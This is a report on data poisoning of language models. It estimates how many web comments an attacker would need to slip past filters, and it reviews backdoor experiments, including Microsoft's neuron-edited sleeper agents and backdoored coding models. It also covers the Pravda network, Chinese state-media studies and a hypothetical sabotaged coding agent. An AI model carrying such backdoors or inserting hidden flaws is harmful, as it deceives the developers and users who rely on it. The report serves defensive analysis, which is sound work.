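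Graf and colleagues give a slightly higher figure, 0.15 per cent, in their introduction. They point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Olmo 3's data. But that share is an upper limit, because an attacker would have to post on every page with a comment section to reach it.

A more realistic goal is 250 surviving documents, the number Souly and colleagues used to plant a simple backdoor in their experiment. If 0.13 per cent of attempted pages yield a surviving document, the attacker would have to try 250 ÷ 0.0013, or about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments.

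The true number is probably higher. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 23 per cent of pages with comments let visitors post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to try more than 800,000 pages. The estimate also leaves out spam protection, moderators and the chance that the crawler never returns to the page.

A bigger problem is that 250 comments contain far less poison than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. At roughly 50 tokens each, the comments total 12,500 tokens, about 3 per cent of the amount in that experiment. Neither study tested whether so little would be enough.

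The wording of the comments had little effect on whether they passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones, and several rounds of rewording did not significantly improve the poison's chance of passing. The filters score a whole page, so a short comment usually passes or fails with the page around it.

Graf and colleagues also tested advertisements, which let outsiders pay to put their words on other people's pages. They examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because advertisements load only when a page's code runs, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run it. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction could not read. The little text they extracted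 came from the advertising platforms, not the advertisers.

Rewriting works well against the simple backdoor that needs only 250 documents, but much less well against false or slanted claims. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase several hundred pages of each kind of poison. Triggers followed by gibberish survived in 1.2 per cent of pages, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent.

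### Would the comments change a model?

To find out, Graf and colleagues trained five models on web text with a small share of poison that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model assigned the favoured answer the higher probability, and compared this with the rate for a clean model of the same size. Then they tuned the models on clean example conversations, as developers do in post-training. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

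| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the higher dose, tuning removed about 60 per cent of the effect in the smallest model and 86 per cent in the largest. When the poison had no labels marking questions and answers, and so looked more like ordinary writing, no measurable effect remained in the largest model after tuning.

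Hu and colleagues found that their agent backdoor survived clean post-training almost intact in a model three times larger. The trigger may explain the difference, because it can protect a backdoor from clean training, while a general preference for Boeing has no trigger to protect it. If so, it is harder for an outsider to shift a chatbot's opinions than to plant a backdoor.

The results before tuning suggest that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data for beliefs too, at least in small models. Graf and colleagues report only shares, but they used about 40 training tokens per parameter, which gives the amounts. In the 65-million-parameter model, a share of 0.01 per cent, or about 260,000 poisoned tokens, raised the preference by 9.5 points. In the 709-million-parameter model, a share of 0.001 per cent, or about 280,000 tokens, raised it by 11.1 points. The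 other results follow much the same pattern.

If an attacker needs a fixed amount of poisoned text, 280,000 tokens at 50 tokens per comment is about 5,600 surviving comments, which would mean trying some 4 million pages. If the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data instead, 0.001 per cent of the data for the K2 team's largest model would be 3 million comments. That would mean trying about 2.3 billion pages, slightly more than a whole edition of Common Crawl.

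These figures come from a simulation. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, for fear of harming the sites' users, and tested only one open filtering pipeline. Developers of closed models may crawl different sites, discard all comments or check text more strictly.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Public code repositories are also open to outsiders, and the best-known claim of successful poisoning, the DeepSeek R1 case, involves these repositories. The claim rests on the claimants' own blog post, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator's *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), published a few weeks after R1's release. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless treat the claim as fact.

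Pliny's similar claim about another model suggests a different explanation. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to break its rules the day after its release. Pliny said the trick used the chatbot's search tool to fetch instructions seeded on the internet months earlier. The chatbot could retrieve those instructions even if they weren't in the model's training data.

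The same thing could have happened with R1 if the chatbot had web search switched on. Anyone can check this by downloading R1 and testing the trick without search. If it still worked, the tester would also have to try it on models trained before the text appeared, because some phrases get past a model's rules without any poisoning. Until someone publishes such tests, the R1 case is an allegation.

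### Routes that need access

An attacker with access to a supplier, a shared file or a developer's own systems can avoid some or all of the filters applied to web pages.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and comments | The ability to publish | Documented arrival in a public dataset, but no proven effect on a commercial model |
| Shared dataset | Control of the dataset or of something it links to | Demonstrated on private copies |
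| Shared model | The ability to publish or alter a model that others use | Demonstrated by security researchers |
| Data supplier | Work as a contractor, or access to the supplier's systems | Effect of poisoned examples demonstrated; use by a state conjectured |
| Developer | A job there or a stolen login | Effect demonstrated in small models; use by a state conjectured |

Poisoning a shared dataset or model can affect many developers at once. Hershkovitz lists public datasets and model-sharing websites among the main points of attack. A change to one of NVIDIA's pretraining collections, for example, could affect everyone who downloaded it afterwards.

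Microsoft published two pieces of research on such attacks in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) covers coding agents and the post-training supply chain, meaning the datasets and partly trained models that developers get from others. It describes how a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's computer. The agent's user may have had no contact with the supplier of either.

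Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) had described how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could plant a backdoor in a capable agent. The method needs no retraining, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. It therefore uses no poisoned data, and a developer who checked every training document would still miss the backdoor. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents could detect such edits by examining the model's parameters.

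Retraining an existing model to add a backdoor also takes little time and hardware. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how one person made several backdoored coding models on a single graphics chip, each in between 14 minutes and a few hours. Whenever someone asked these models to change the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, their output contained the malicious code. AISLE is a security company with an interest in such warnings, but these modest requirements are consistent with other fine-tuning experiments. The danger is greatest for companies and government agencies that build on a downloaded model, and lower for a frontier developer that trains its own from scratch.

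Contractors at data suppliers could poison the private data that frontier developers use in post-training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, 90 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor, though later clean training disabled it. If each example took a few hours to write, one person could produce 90 in a couple of months. A contractor who only rates answers would have much less influence, since a general backdoor required poisoning about 5 per cent of the ratings in Rando and Tramèr's experiments.

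Reviewers at the supplier or the developer might catch the poisoned examples, and the contractor may not know whose model the examples will train. Some American suppliers also sell to Chinese developers, so a Chinese agent who poisoned a supplier's tasks without knowing the customer could damage a Chinese model.

An insider at the developer has the most control, because they can choose which model to poison, add the poison after the filters have run and decide how much to use. The results of Hu and colleagues and of Souly and colleagues are therefore a better guide to an insider's chances than to an outsider's. An intelligence service could get the same access with an employee's stolen login. But changes to internal files may leave records that lead investigators to an account, whereas a comment on someone else's website may be impossible to trace.

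## Have states already put propaganda into training data, and has it worked?

State propaganda has reached the text that trains language models, and there is good evidence that some of it affects their answers. The clearest evidence concerns news that China's government scripts or curates for its own people. No public evidence shows that a state has planted material to change a rival's models and succeeded. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. Its articles have turned up in chatbots' answers, but in the proven cases the chatbots found them by searching the web, which does not change the model.

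### A network with few readers

In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed a network of at least 193 websites that spread pro-Russian material. According to VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), the oldest sites date from 2013 and carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the operators added sites for Ukrainian towns, including some under occupation or near the front line. In June 2023 they launched five more for Western countries, with names such as pravda-fr and pravda-en. Researchers now call all these sites the Pravda network.

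The sites publish only copied material. Software takes posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, then translates and republishes them around the clock. The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months. The translation was crude, and one French article called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "The Column".

Logos and an email address on old versions of the sites led VIGINUM to TigerWeb, a web design company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had worked in 2015 and 2016 for a company under Crimea's Russian-backed government. The network also resembled Inforos, a group of websites that the US government attributes to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. VIGINUM suggested that TigerWeb might be working for a customer but could not identify one. TigerWeb's part in building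 the network is well documented, but Russian state sponsorship remains a hypothesis.

The network has grown a great deal since then. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, describes new sites for countries across Europe, Africa and Asia. The most quoted figure, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). This American non-profit extrapolated the figure from a sample that left out some of the busiest sites, so the true number is probably higher. Many accounts mistake this estimate for a count of articles published in 2024. Desmarais (2026), *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda*, cites figures from the news-rating company NewsGuard showing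 that the network had 370 sites by April 2026, 286 of them active.

Links to the network have also spread on Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 of them in 44 languages. This is weaker evidence of contamination than it sounds, because nearly 80 per cent were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and most links pointed to crimea-news, one of the old local sites. A link also does not include the text of the linked article. Some of the Ukrainian articles with these links described Russian military losses, and such accounts do little to serve the Kremlin.

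### Are AI systems the intended audience?

The American Sunlight Project argued that the network appears designed to flood language models with pro-Kremlin text, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The main reason to think so is that the network publishes a lot but has few readers. NewsGuard reported that pravda-en.com had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT, Russia's state broadcaster for foreign audiences. The network's Telegram channels had 43 followers on average. DFRLab also found that the main English site gives crawlers a full list of its pages, which makes them easy to copy.

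Supporters of this view often quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow who makes propaganda for Russia. In January 2025 he told a meeting of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark shows that people in Moscow were discussing the idea. But Dougan is known for running separate fake news sites, and NewsGuard gave no evidence that he spoke for TigerWeb.

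Each of the other clues has an ordinary explanation. A site with almost no readers may be a failure, and automated copying costs so little that its owner might not care. Lists of pages help search engines as well as training crawlers, and TigerWeb sells search promotion to ordinary businesses. VIGINUM found that pravda-fr ranked high on Google for narrow queries about current events. It thought the operators wanted to reach a wide audience, and did not mention AI.

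The network's history is ambiguous too. Its operators were copying local news in bulk years before ChatGPT existed, but they launched the Western sites about seven months after its release. A contractor also has reason to exaggerate its influence on AI, since that might persuade officials to keep paying. And pages built to rank well in search engines will also reach chatbots, whatever their owner intended. DFRLab calls the intention to shape language models "almost certain", which is more confident than this evidence allows.

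### Why one audit found 33 per cent and another 5 per cent

Within a few weeks of each other, two teams tested how often chatbots repeat the network's claims and got very different results. The first audit was NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The second was *LLMs grooming or data voids?* by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, published in the Harvard Misinformation Review in October 2025.

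| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions for each chatbot | 45, about 15 false claims | 13, each asked eight times |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers counted as false | 33.55% | 5% |
| What counted as false | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
| Answers with links to the network | 56 (12%), all to false stories | 34 (8%) |

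The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. NewsGuard tested each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting past a chatbot's safety rules. A chatbot that writes a false article on request has failed a safety test, but it hasn't necessarily absorbed propaganda. Chatbots sometimes failed on neutral questions too. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact.

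Alyukov and colleagues used 13 questions, of which five came from NewsGuard, three were about well-known claims that reputable outlets had debunked, and five were about obscure claims in Pravda articles.

The two audits also scored answers differently. If a chatbot repeated a claim but urged caution, NewsGuard marked the answer as misinformation, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. The audits' results are much closer for links, which require less judgement to count.

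The results also depended on which chatbots each audit tested. Gemini's rate of 13.5 per cent means it gave 14 of the 21 false answers in the second audit, while nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from Microsoft's Copilot. The second audit left out six chatbots that NewsGuard had tested, including Mistral's Le Chat and Perplexity. Companies also had almost seven weeks between the audits to block the sites NewsGuard had publicised, though it is not known whether any did.

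Both samples are smaller than their number of answers suggests. Repeating 13 questions eight times shows how consistent a chatbot is but adds no new subjects. The second audit describes itself as preliminary and criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results mainly to data voids, subjects with so few reliable sources that poor ones dominate search results. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to those about obscure Pravda claims. None appeared in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims, for which the chatbots used the good sources available.

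This explanation fits the links well but does not rule out manipulation. An invented story creates its own data void, because no reliable outlet has covered an event that did not happen. Until a fact-checker notices, a search for the story's details will return mostly pages from the people who spread it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that this one does, because the Pravda sites copy material on every subject instead of concentrating on neglected ones. Even indiscriminate copying will fill some gaps, however, so the network can benefit from data voids without targeting them.

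### What the audits reveal about training

Because the audits tested finished chatbots, most of which could search the web, they could not separate what a model had learned in training from what it had just found online. At least one of NewsGuard's examples must have come from a search. A chatbot answered the Azov question by citing a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez published NewsGuard's audit on 6 March, and no developer could have trained a new model on the article and released it in two weeks.

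Many readers nevertheless took the audit as proof of poisoned training data. NewsGuard encouraged this reading by writing that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI, although the chatbots in its test had cited 92 articles. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented the audit's finding about chatbot answers as a finding about training data.

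The second audit also cannot show that training data is free of propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions. But links come from searches, so a model that had learned the network's claims in training could repeat them without any link. Of the 21 false answers, 17 did not use a Pravda link as support. Those answers might have come from training, from other websites or from the model's own mistakes. To find out whether they came from training, researchers would need to test the model without search and compare it with one trained without the disputed text, as with the DeepSeek R1 claim.

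The effect of search results is easier to isolate. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models articles from different countries' state media to read before answering questions about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country that published the articles, most strongly when the articles were in English and meant for foreigners.

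A company can reverse such an effect by blocking a site, but only if it knows which sites to block. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to mark which of 2,183 search results in nine languages supported Russian propaganda narratives. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the marked results, because the same narratives also appeared on mainstream sites. The best language model they tried did better, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

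It is also hard to tell from later audits why chatbots repeat false claims. Mezha's *ChatGPT, Meta AI and other chatbots lie twice as often* reports a NewsGuard test from later in 2025 in which ten chatbots repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time. The test covered false news of all kinds, so the figure does not measure Russian influence. In April 2026 NewsGuard found that Le Chat repeated false claims about Russia, Iran and China in 50 per cent of its English answers and 56.6 per cent of its French ones.

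In June the Institute of the Estonian Language published a test of 60 models with 75 questions in three languages. According to Desmarais, all four Mistral models scored below 40 per cent at recognising Kremlin talking points, and at least 12 of their answers referred to sanctioned sources such as RT and Sputnik. NewsGuard considers the Pravda network the likely cause of Mistral's poor results. The references to RT and Sputnik suggest that openly Russian sources also contributed.

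*Friend or Foe?* (2026), an audit of four open models that share a base but had different later training, tests them on ten disputed claims about the war in Ukraine, such as denials of the killings at Bucha. When questioned in Russian, a model tuned for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, while one tuned for Russian speakers rejected it most firmly. Because the models share a base, differences in the web pages used in pretraining cannot explain this. A poor result may therefore come from a developer's choices in later training.

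### What the web crawl contains

DFRLab's April 2026 study, *Pravda in the pipeline*, looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a web archive used to train AI models. The archive held 37 pages from the main English Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a small part of the site's output, since DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* had earlier counted 257,800 articles there.

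To find out whether such pages reach a model, DFRLab gave the opening sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not gone through post-training, and checked whether it produced the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the researchers tested it on other state propaganda instead.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Recall by the model |
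|---|---|---|
| RT article from January 2023 about alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site from Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | None found |
| News sites from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without article text | None found |
| Press release on a Glassbridge site for a documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Full text | Almost word for word |

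Common Crawl's crawler did not save the text of the Glassbridge news articles because it loads only when a browser runs the page's code. The crawler did save the press releases, which were part of the page itself. Loading the news text separately was a poor choice if the operators wanted it to reach AI developers.

The RT result is good evidence that the article was in Llama's training data. It does not show that the model treats the article as true, since a model may reproduce a text and still call it false when asked. The absence of Doppelgänger material is only weak evidence that the training data excluded it, because models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly text that occurs many times. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising any.

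DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. The first claim is fair if it means that Common Crawl contains propaganda, but the second goes further than the evidence. If a developer kept one document in 26, as the Olmo 3 team did, about 1,500 of the 40,000 pages would remain, spread over every subject the site covers. DFRLab also cites the 250-document experiment, but planting a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is much easier than changing how it answers questions about Ukraine. Nobody has yet published a test of a large model trained on the web after the network's pages became common.

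### China's state media and the Nature studies

The most thorough evidence that propaganda affects models through training concerns China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) combined six studies. It started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

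| Study | What the researchers did | Main result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compared the state articles with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset | 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long runs of words with them | Measurement |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of state news | Models completed about 3 to 10% almost exactly | Measurement |
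| 3 | Trained Llama 2 13B further on state-scripted news | After 6,400 documents, it gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time | Experiment on training data |
| 4 | Asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English | Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons | Experiment on language |
| 5 | Repeated the comparison with real users' questions and other models | The same pattern | Experiment on language |
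| 6 | Compared answers about 37 countries in the local language and in English | Less press freedom went with more favourable local-language answers | Correlation |

State-scripted text is most common in documents about political subjects. Depending on the keyword, between 3 and 24 per cent of CulturaX documents about Chinese leaders and institutions matched the state articles, while documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from elsewhere on the web, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in the training data.

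Study 3 is the only one that changed a model's training data, so it is the only direct evidence that the propaganda itself can change a model's answers. The researchers trained copies of the model on three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, state-controlled news on similar subjects that did not follow a script, and ordinary web pages. All three made the model more favourable to China's government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on scripted news, the model answered that China was not an autocracy when asked in Chinese. The original model had answered that it was.

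The figure of almost 80 per cent compares the retrained model with the original, so 50 per cent would mean no change. It is not the share of answers that were propaganda. The experiment probably overstates the effect that state news would have in commercial training, because Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text and the researchers added the state news near the end of its training, when new material has the most influence. They got similar results with Llama 3.1, but say they do not know how closely their method resembles what companies do.

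Studies 4 and 5 are also experiments, but they test the effect of changing only the language of a question. Asking in Chinese leads to answers more favourable to China, but the studies do not show why. State media may be the reason, but ordinary Chinese writing may also be more favourable to China than English writing is, or developers may do less post-training in Chinese. On questions unrelated to China, the judges chose the Chinese answer 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, which rules out models simply being more positive about everything in Chinese.

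Study 6 covers countries that are home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language, which makes one government's influence on the language easier to see. The results are consistent with controlled media affecting models, but countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in many other ways. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but argue that state media control explains all six results better than any alternative.

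That argument is persuasive for China, where Waight and colleagues traced the text into the data and tested its effect, but weaker for the other countries, where they did neither. Most of the models they tested are old, but they repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 with the newest models at publication and reported the same results.

For comparison, they also put their questions to DeepSeek-R1, whose developer must follow Chinese rules on what a model may say. It gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99 per cent of the questions. Direct control of a developer seems to have a much stronger effect than influence through the web.

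### Open state media and covert poisoning

China's control of its press is not data poisoning in the sense used here, because poisoning requires an intention to change a model. The government scripted much of this news to influence Chinese readers, and began doing so long before anyone trained a chatbot. Waight and colleagues think the influence on AI has so far been "indirect and unintentional", but they warn that governments may now start to seek it. The scripting is partly covert, since commercial newspapers print the articles too, but the people it deceives are the newspapers' readers.

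The Pravda network's operators hide who they are and may well want to influence AI, but there is no evidence that the network has had an effect through training. Its articles would also add little new material, since they are copied from Russian state media and Telegram posts. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million pages from Russia's state outlets in the English part of FineWeb. Even if half of those are repeat captures, as in their whole collection, the rest would be about 100 times the number of English Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl. The network may matter more in smaller languages, because it translates material into them that state outlets do not.

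Li and colleagues identified 118 million state-media pages in the data from 136 countries, including Russia. The United States had the most in English. They divided the outlets into those that governments control and those with editorial independence, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets' share of the English state-media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in mid-2025. Part of the rise comes from applying 2025 labels to every year, because the US government's foreign broadcasters moved into the controlled group only in 2025. With 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

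The last jump, from late 2024, happened mainly because independent outlets stopped letting crawlers copy their pages. Their page counts fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed far less. A government may therefore be able to get its views into training data without a secret operation, by keeping its news open to crawlers while others block them. In English the effect is probably small, because state media of all kinds made up only 0.19 per cent of FineWeb's pages in 2025. Their share is much higher in some smaller languages, such as Belarusian (7.8 per cent) and Uyghur (17.8 per cent).

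Some developers have begun to remove this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Latvian model for 34 European languages. Its developers first excluded websites on official lists of banned propaganda outlets, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what remained. They then sorted the Russian text into 200 groups by subject and deleted the groups on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, which made up about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. Sorting by subject cannot distinguish a Kremlin article about the war from an independent Russian journalist's report on it, so the method removes both.

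## What would a state gain by corrupting a rival's training data, and what would hold it back?

A state might corrupt a rival's training data to slow the rival's research, weaken its software or make its weapons misidentify what is on a battlefield. The motive is plausible, since governments have sabotaged rivals' technology with doctored goods and malicious programs since at least the 1980s. But poisoned data is much harder to direct at a chosen target than those were, and a spy with enough access to poison a rival's data well could often gain more by copying it.

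### The case for sabotage

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, has made the case for poisoning most openly. Conti's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute in 2025, urged the United States to secretly poison rival militaries' AI systems in peacetime so that the systems would fail in a war. Conti wrote it in a personal capacity while a graduate student at the Army's law school, so it is not evidence of American policy. Hershkovitz describes much the same opportunity from the defender's side. The case assumes that rivals depend on data they do not control, that corrupting it is cheap, that the culprit can deny it, and that the effects can be delayed until a crisis.

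Language model developers depend on outside data. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) quotes Zhang Xi, a Beijing professor of cyberspace security, as saying that a shortage of good Chinese text pushes developers in China towards machine-translated and synthetic material. Conti thinks American military systems are exposed too, because some rely on open-source, commercial or foreign data. But outsiders cannot easily alter recordings an army makes with its own sensors.

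The American military's Maven Smart System, which helps to choose targets, draws on satellites, data brokers, social media and the military's own drones and sensors, according to the Brennan Center, an American legal think tank. A rival can influence some of those sources, but they supply the data that Maven analyses, which is not necessarily the data its models were trained on. For example, a decoy tank in a satellite photograph may fool the system without changing any model.

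Poisoning is easy only in its simplest forms. Anyone can publish web pages, and in experiments a few hundred documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, but planting more useful behaviour has taken far more poisoned data. Conti calls poisoning "relatively low-cost", yet also writes that the surest method, a compromised engineer inside the rival's programme, is the hardest and riskiest. The argument therefore combines the ease of simple poisoning with the results of using an insider. Conti adds that placing agents in foreign laboratories "is not hypothetical", and cites a figure that over 90 per cent of Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay after graduating. That figure is not evidence of poisoning, and if anything it means that few of those graduates return to jobs in China where they could do it.

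Hershkovitz argues more convincingly that defenders must spend far more on detecting and repairing damage than attackers spend on causing it. Even a failed attack could force a developer to search trillions of tokens.

A state can deny planting anonymous web comments much more easily than it can deny recruiting an engineer, who can confess. The corrupted system's behaviour may also point to a culprit. If a Chinese drone ignored only vehicles with a certain American marking, investigators would naturally suspect the United States, although another country might have framed it. Secrecy also limits what the saboteur gains, because a government cannot deter anyone with damage it denies causing.

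The last premise is that poison can lie dormant. Hershkovitz warns that an adversary could plant it years before a crisis and leave defenders unsure whether their models are clean. This is technically plausible, since Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor survived later training. But leading developers replace their models often, and each new model would have to learn the same backdoor. A state planning to use it on the first day of a war could not be sure it was still there. Checking would mean using the trigger on a working system, which might expose it. Somebody would also have to deliver the trigger at the right moment.

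### Possible targets

The access a saboteur needs and the likely gain depend heavily on the target. The entries below are estimates because no confirmed case exists for any of these systems.

| Target | Access needed | What success would look like | When someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language model | Publishing on the web might be enough for a simple backdoor; anything more reliable probably needs an insider or supplier | Slanted answers on one subject, or a hidden trigger | General damage before release; a slant once people test for it; a backdoor perhaps only when somebody uses it |
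| Widely used coding model | Probably an insider or a stolen login | Slightly more security flaws in a rival's software | Perhaps after months, from a pattern in the flaws |
| Military recognition system | An insider, a contractor or a supplier of recordings | Failure to recognise certain vehicles | Ordinary errors in trials; a triggered failure in combat |
| Military decision-support system | An insider, or control of an outside data source | Bad priorities, delay and mistrust | Possibly never, because bad advice has many causes |

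Poisoning a frontier language model would reach the most people but offer the least definite gain. Hershkovitz argues that poisoning has an advantage over ordinary propaganda because it can influence users who never see the original falsehood, through a summary or recommendation from a tool they trust. If analysts and their AI tools both rely on the same corrupted Wikipedia article, the analysts will not catch the error when they check the tools' output. This danger is real, but a state would find it hard to plan an operation around it. A small shift in answers about Taiwan might influence some readers over several years, and the government responsible could not easily distinguish that influence from the effect of the news.

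Poisoning a coding model offers a more concrete gain. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in 2028, after Chinese intelligence has spent years and billions of dollars breaking into software one system at a time. In their scenario, a handful of AI agents write most American code, so corrupting one of them weakens thousands of systems at once. The poisoned agent adds flaws only to software it identifies as American, for example from the naming style of federal contractors, and adds few enough to stay within the normal error rate. Once the poisoning is discovered, companies and agencies cannot tell safe code from poisoned code and have to rewrite years of work.

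Banerjee and Aarne also suggest a narrower trigger, a secret phrase that Chinese agents inside American companies would place in chosen files. But an agent who can edit those files could often insert a flaw directly. Using the model would hide the agent's part in the sabotage and spread the flaws across more of the company's code, though it would require a second, much harder operation against the AI developer.

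In practice, someone could notice the flaws sooner than the nine months it takes in the fictional scenario. The evidence would be in the finished software, where anyone could look for it, and AI tools now find such flaws much faster than people can. A third country might also use these tools to find the flaws and exploit them against both sides.

The link between poisoning and advantage is clearest for military recognition systems. A tank might survive if a drone fails to recognise it. But the data is harder to reach, and armies can test the trained model. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, notes that operators can in principle check whether a model has identified a vehicle correctly and retrain it if it was wrong. Tests that did not include a hidden marker would miss it, but repeated failures against vehicles with the same marking might soon reveal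 it. Conti's more careful claim is that corrupted examples "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification", which is a weaker effect than making American vehicles invisible.

Decision-support systems, which recommend targets, routes or priorities, are harder to check. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an American corps that, using Maven, needed only 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. A force that relies this heavily on software has a lot to lose if the software fails, and far fewer people who might notice a strange recommendation. Conti expects mistrust alone to help an attacker, because commanders who doubted their software would return to slower human methods.

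Faulty advice may also hurt people the saboteur did not intend to harm. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, warns that such systems can lead to misidentified targets, more civilian casualties or unintended escalation even when a human is formally in control. A state that made a nuclear-armed rival's software less reliable would add to those risks.

The spread of military AI has made data a more attractive target. Bresnick and Probasco argue in *The Data Is the Target* (2026) that AI analysis of large amounts of data "opens the door to data corruption as a military strategy", with potentially profound consequences for civilians who use data. They point out that the United States has used Maven for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, that Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar tools, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases.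 Banerjee and Aarne thought sabotage unlikely for now partly because AI was not yet central to weapons, but these developments weaken that reason.

In war, a state can instead mislead a rival's AI system by falsifying the data the system analyzes. False radar tracks or staged photographs take effect when the system processes them, so a commander can choose the moment. Poisoned training data has no effect until the rival next trains a model on it. A military that wants to mislead Maven next week therefore has good reason to falsify the system's incoming data rather than its training data.

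### Farewell, Stuxnet and fast16

The best-known precedent began in 1981, when France told the United States that a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, codenamed Farewell, had supplied 4,000 documents about Soviet theft of Western technology, including a list of items the KGB still wanted. Gus Weiss, then on the National Security Council staff, proposed supplying those items, altered so that they would seem genuine on arrival and fail later. According to Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory.

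Weiss wrote that the operation was a great success and that the Soviets never detected it. Weiss had proposed the operation and so had reason to think well of it, but was also in a position to know, and the CIA published the account. KGB veteran Mikhail Leontyev told a newspaper that the KGB had checked its secret purchases thoroughly.

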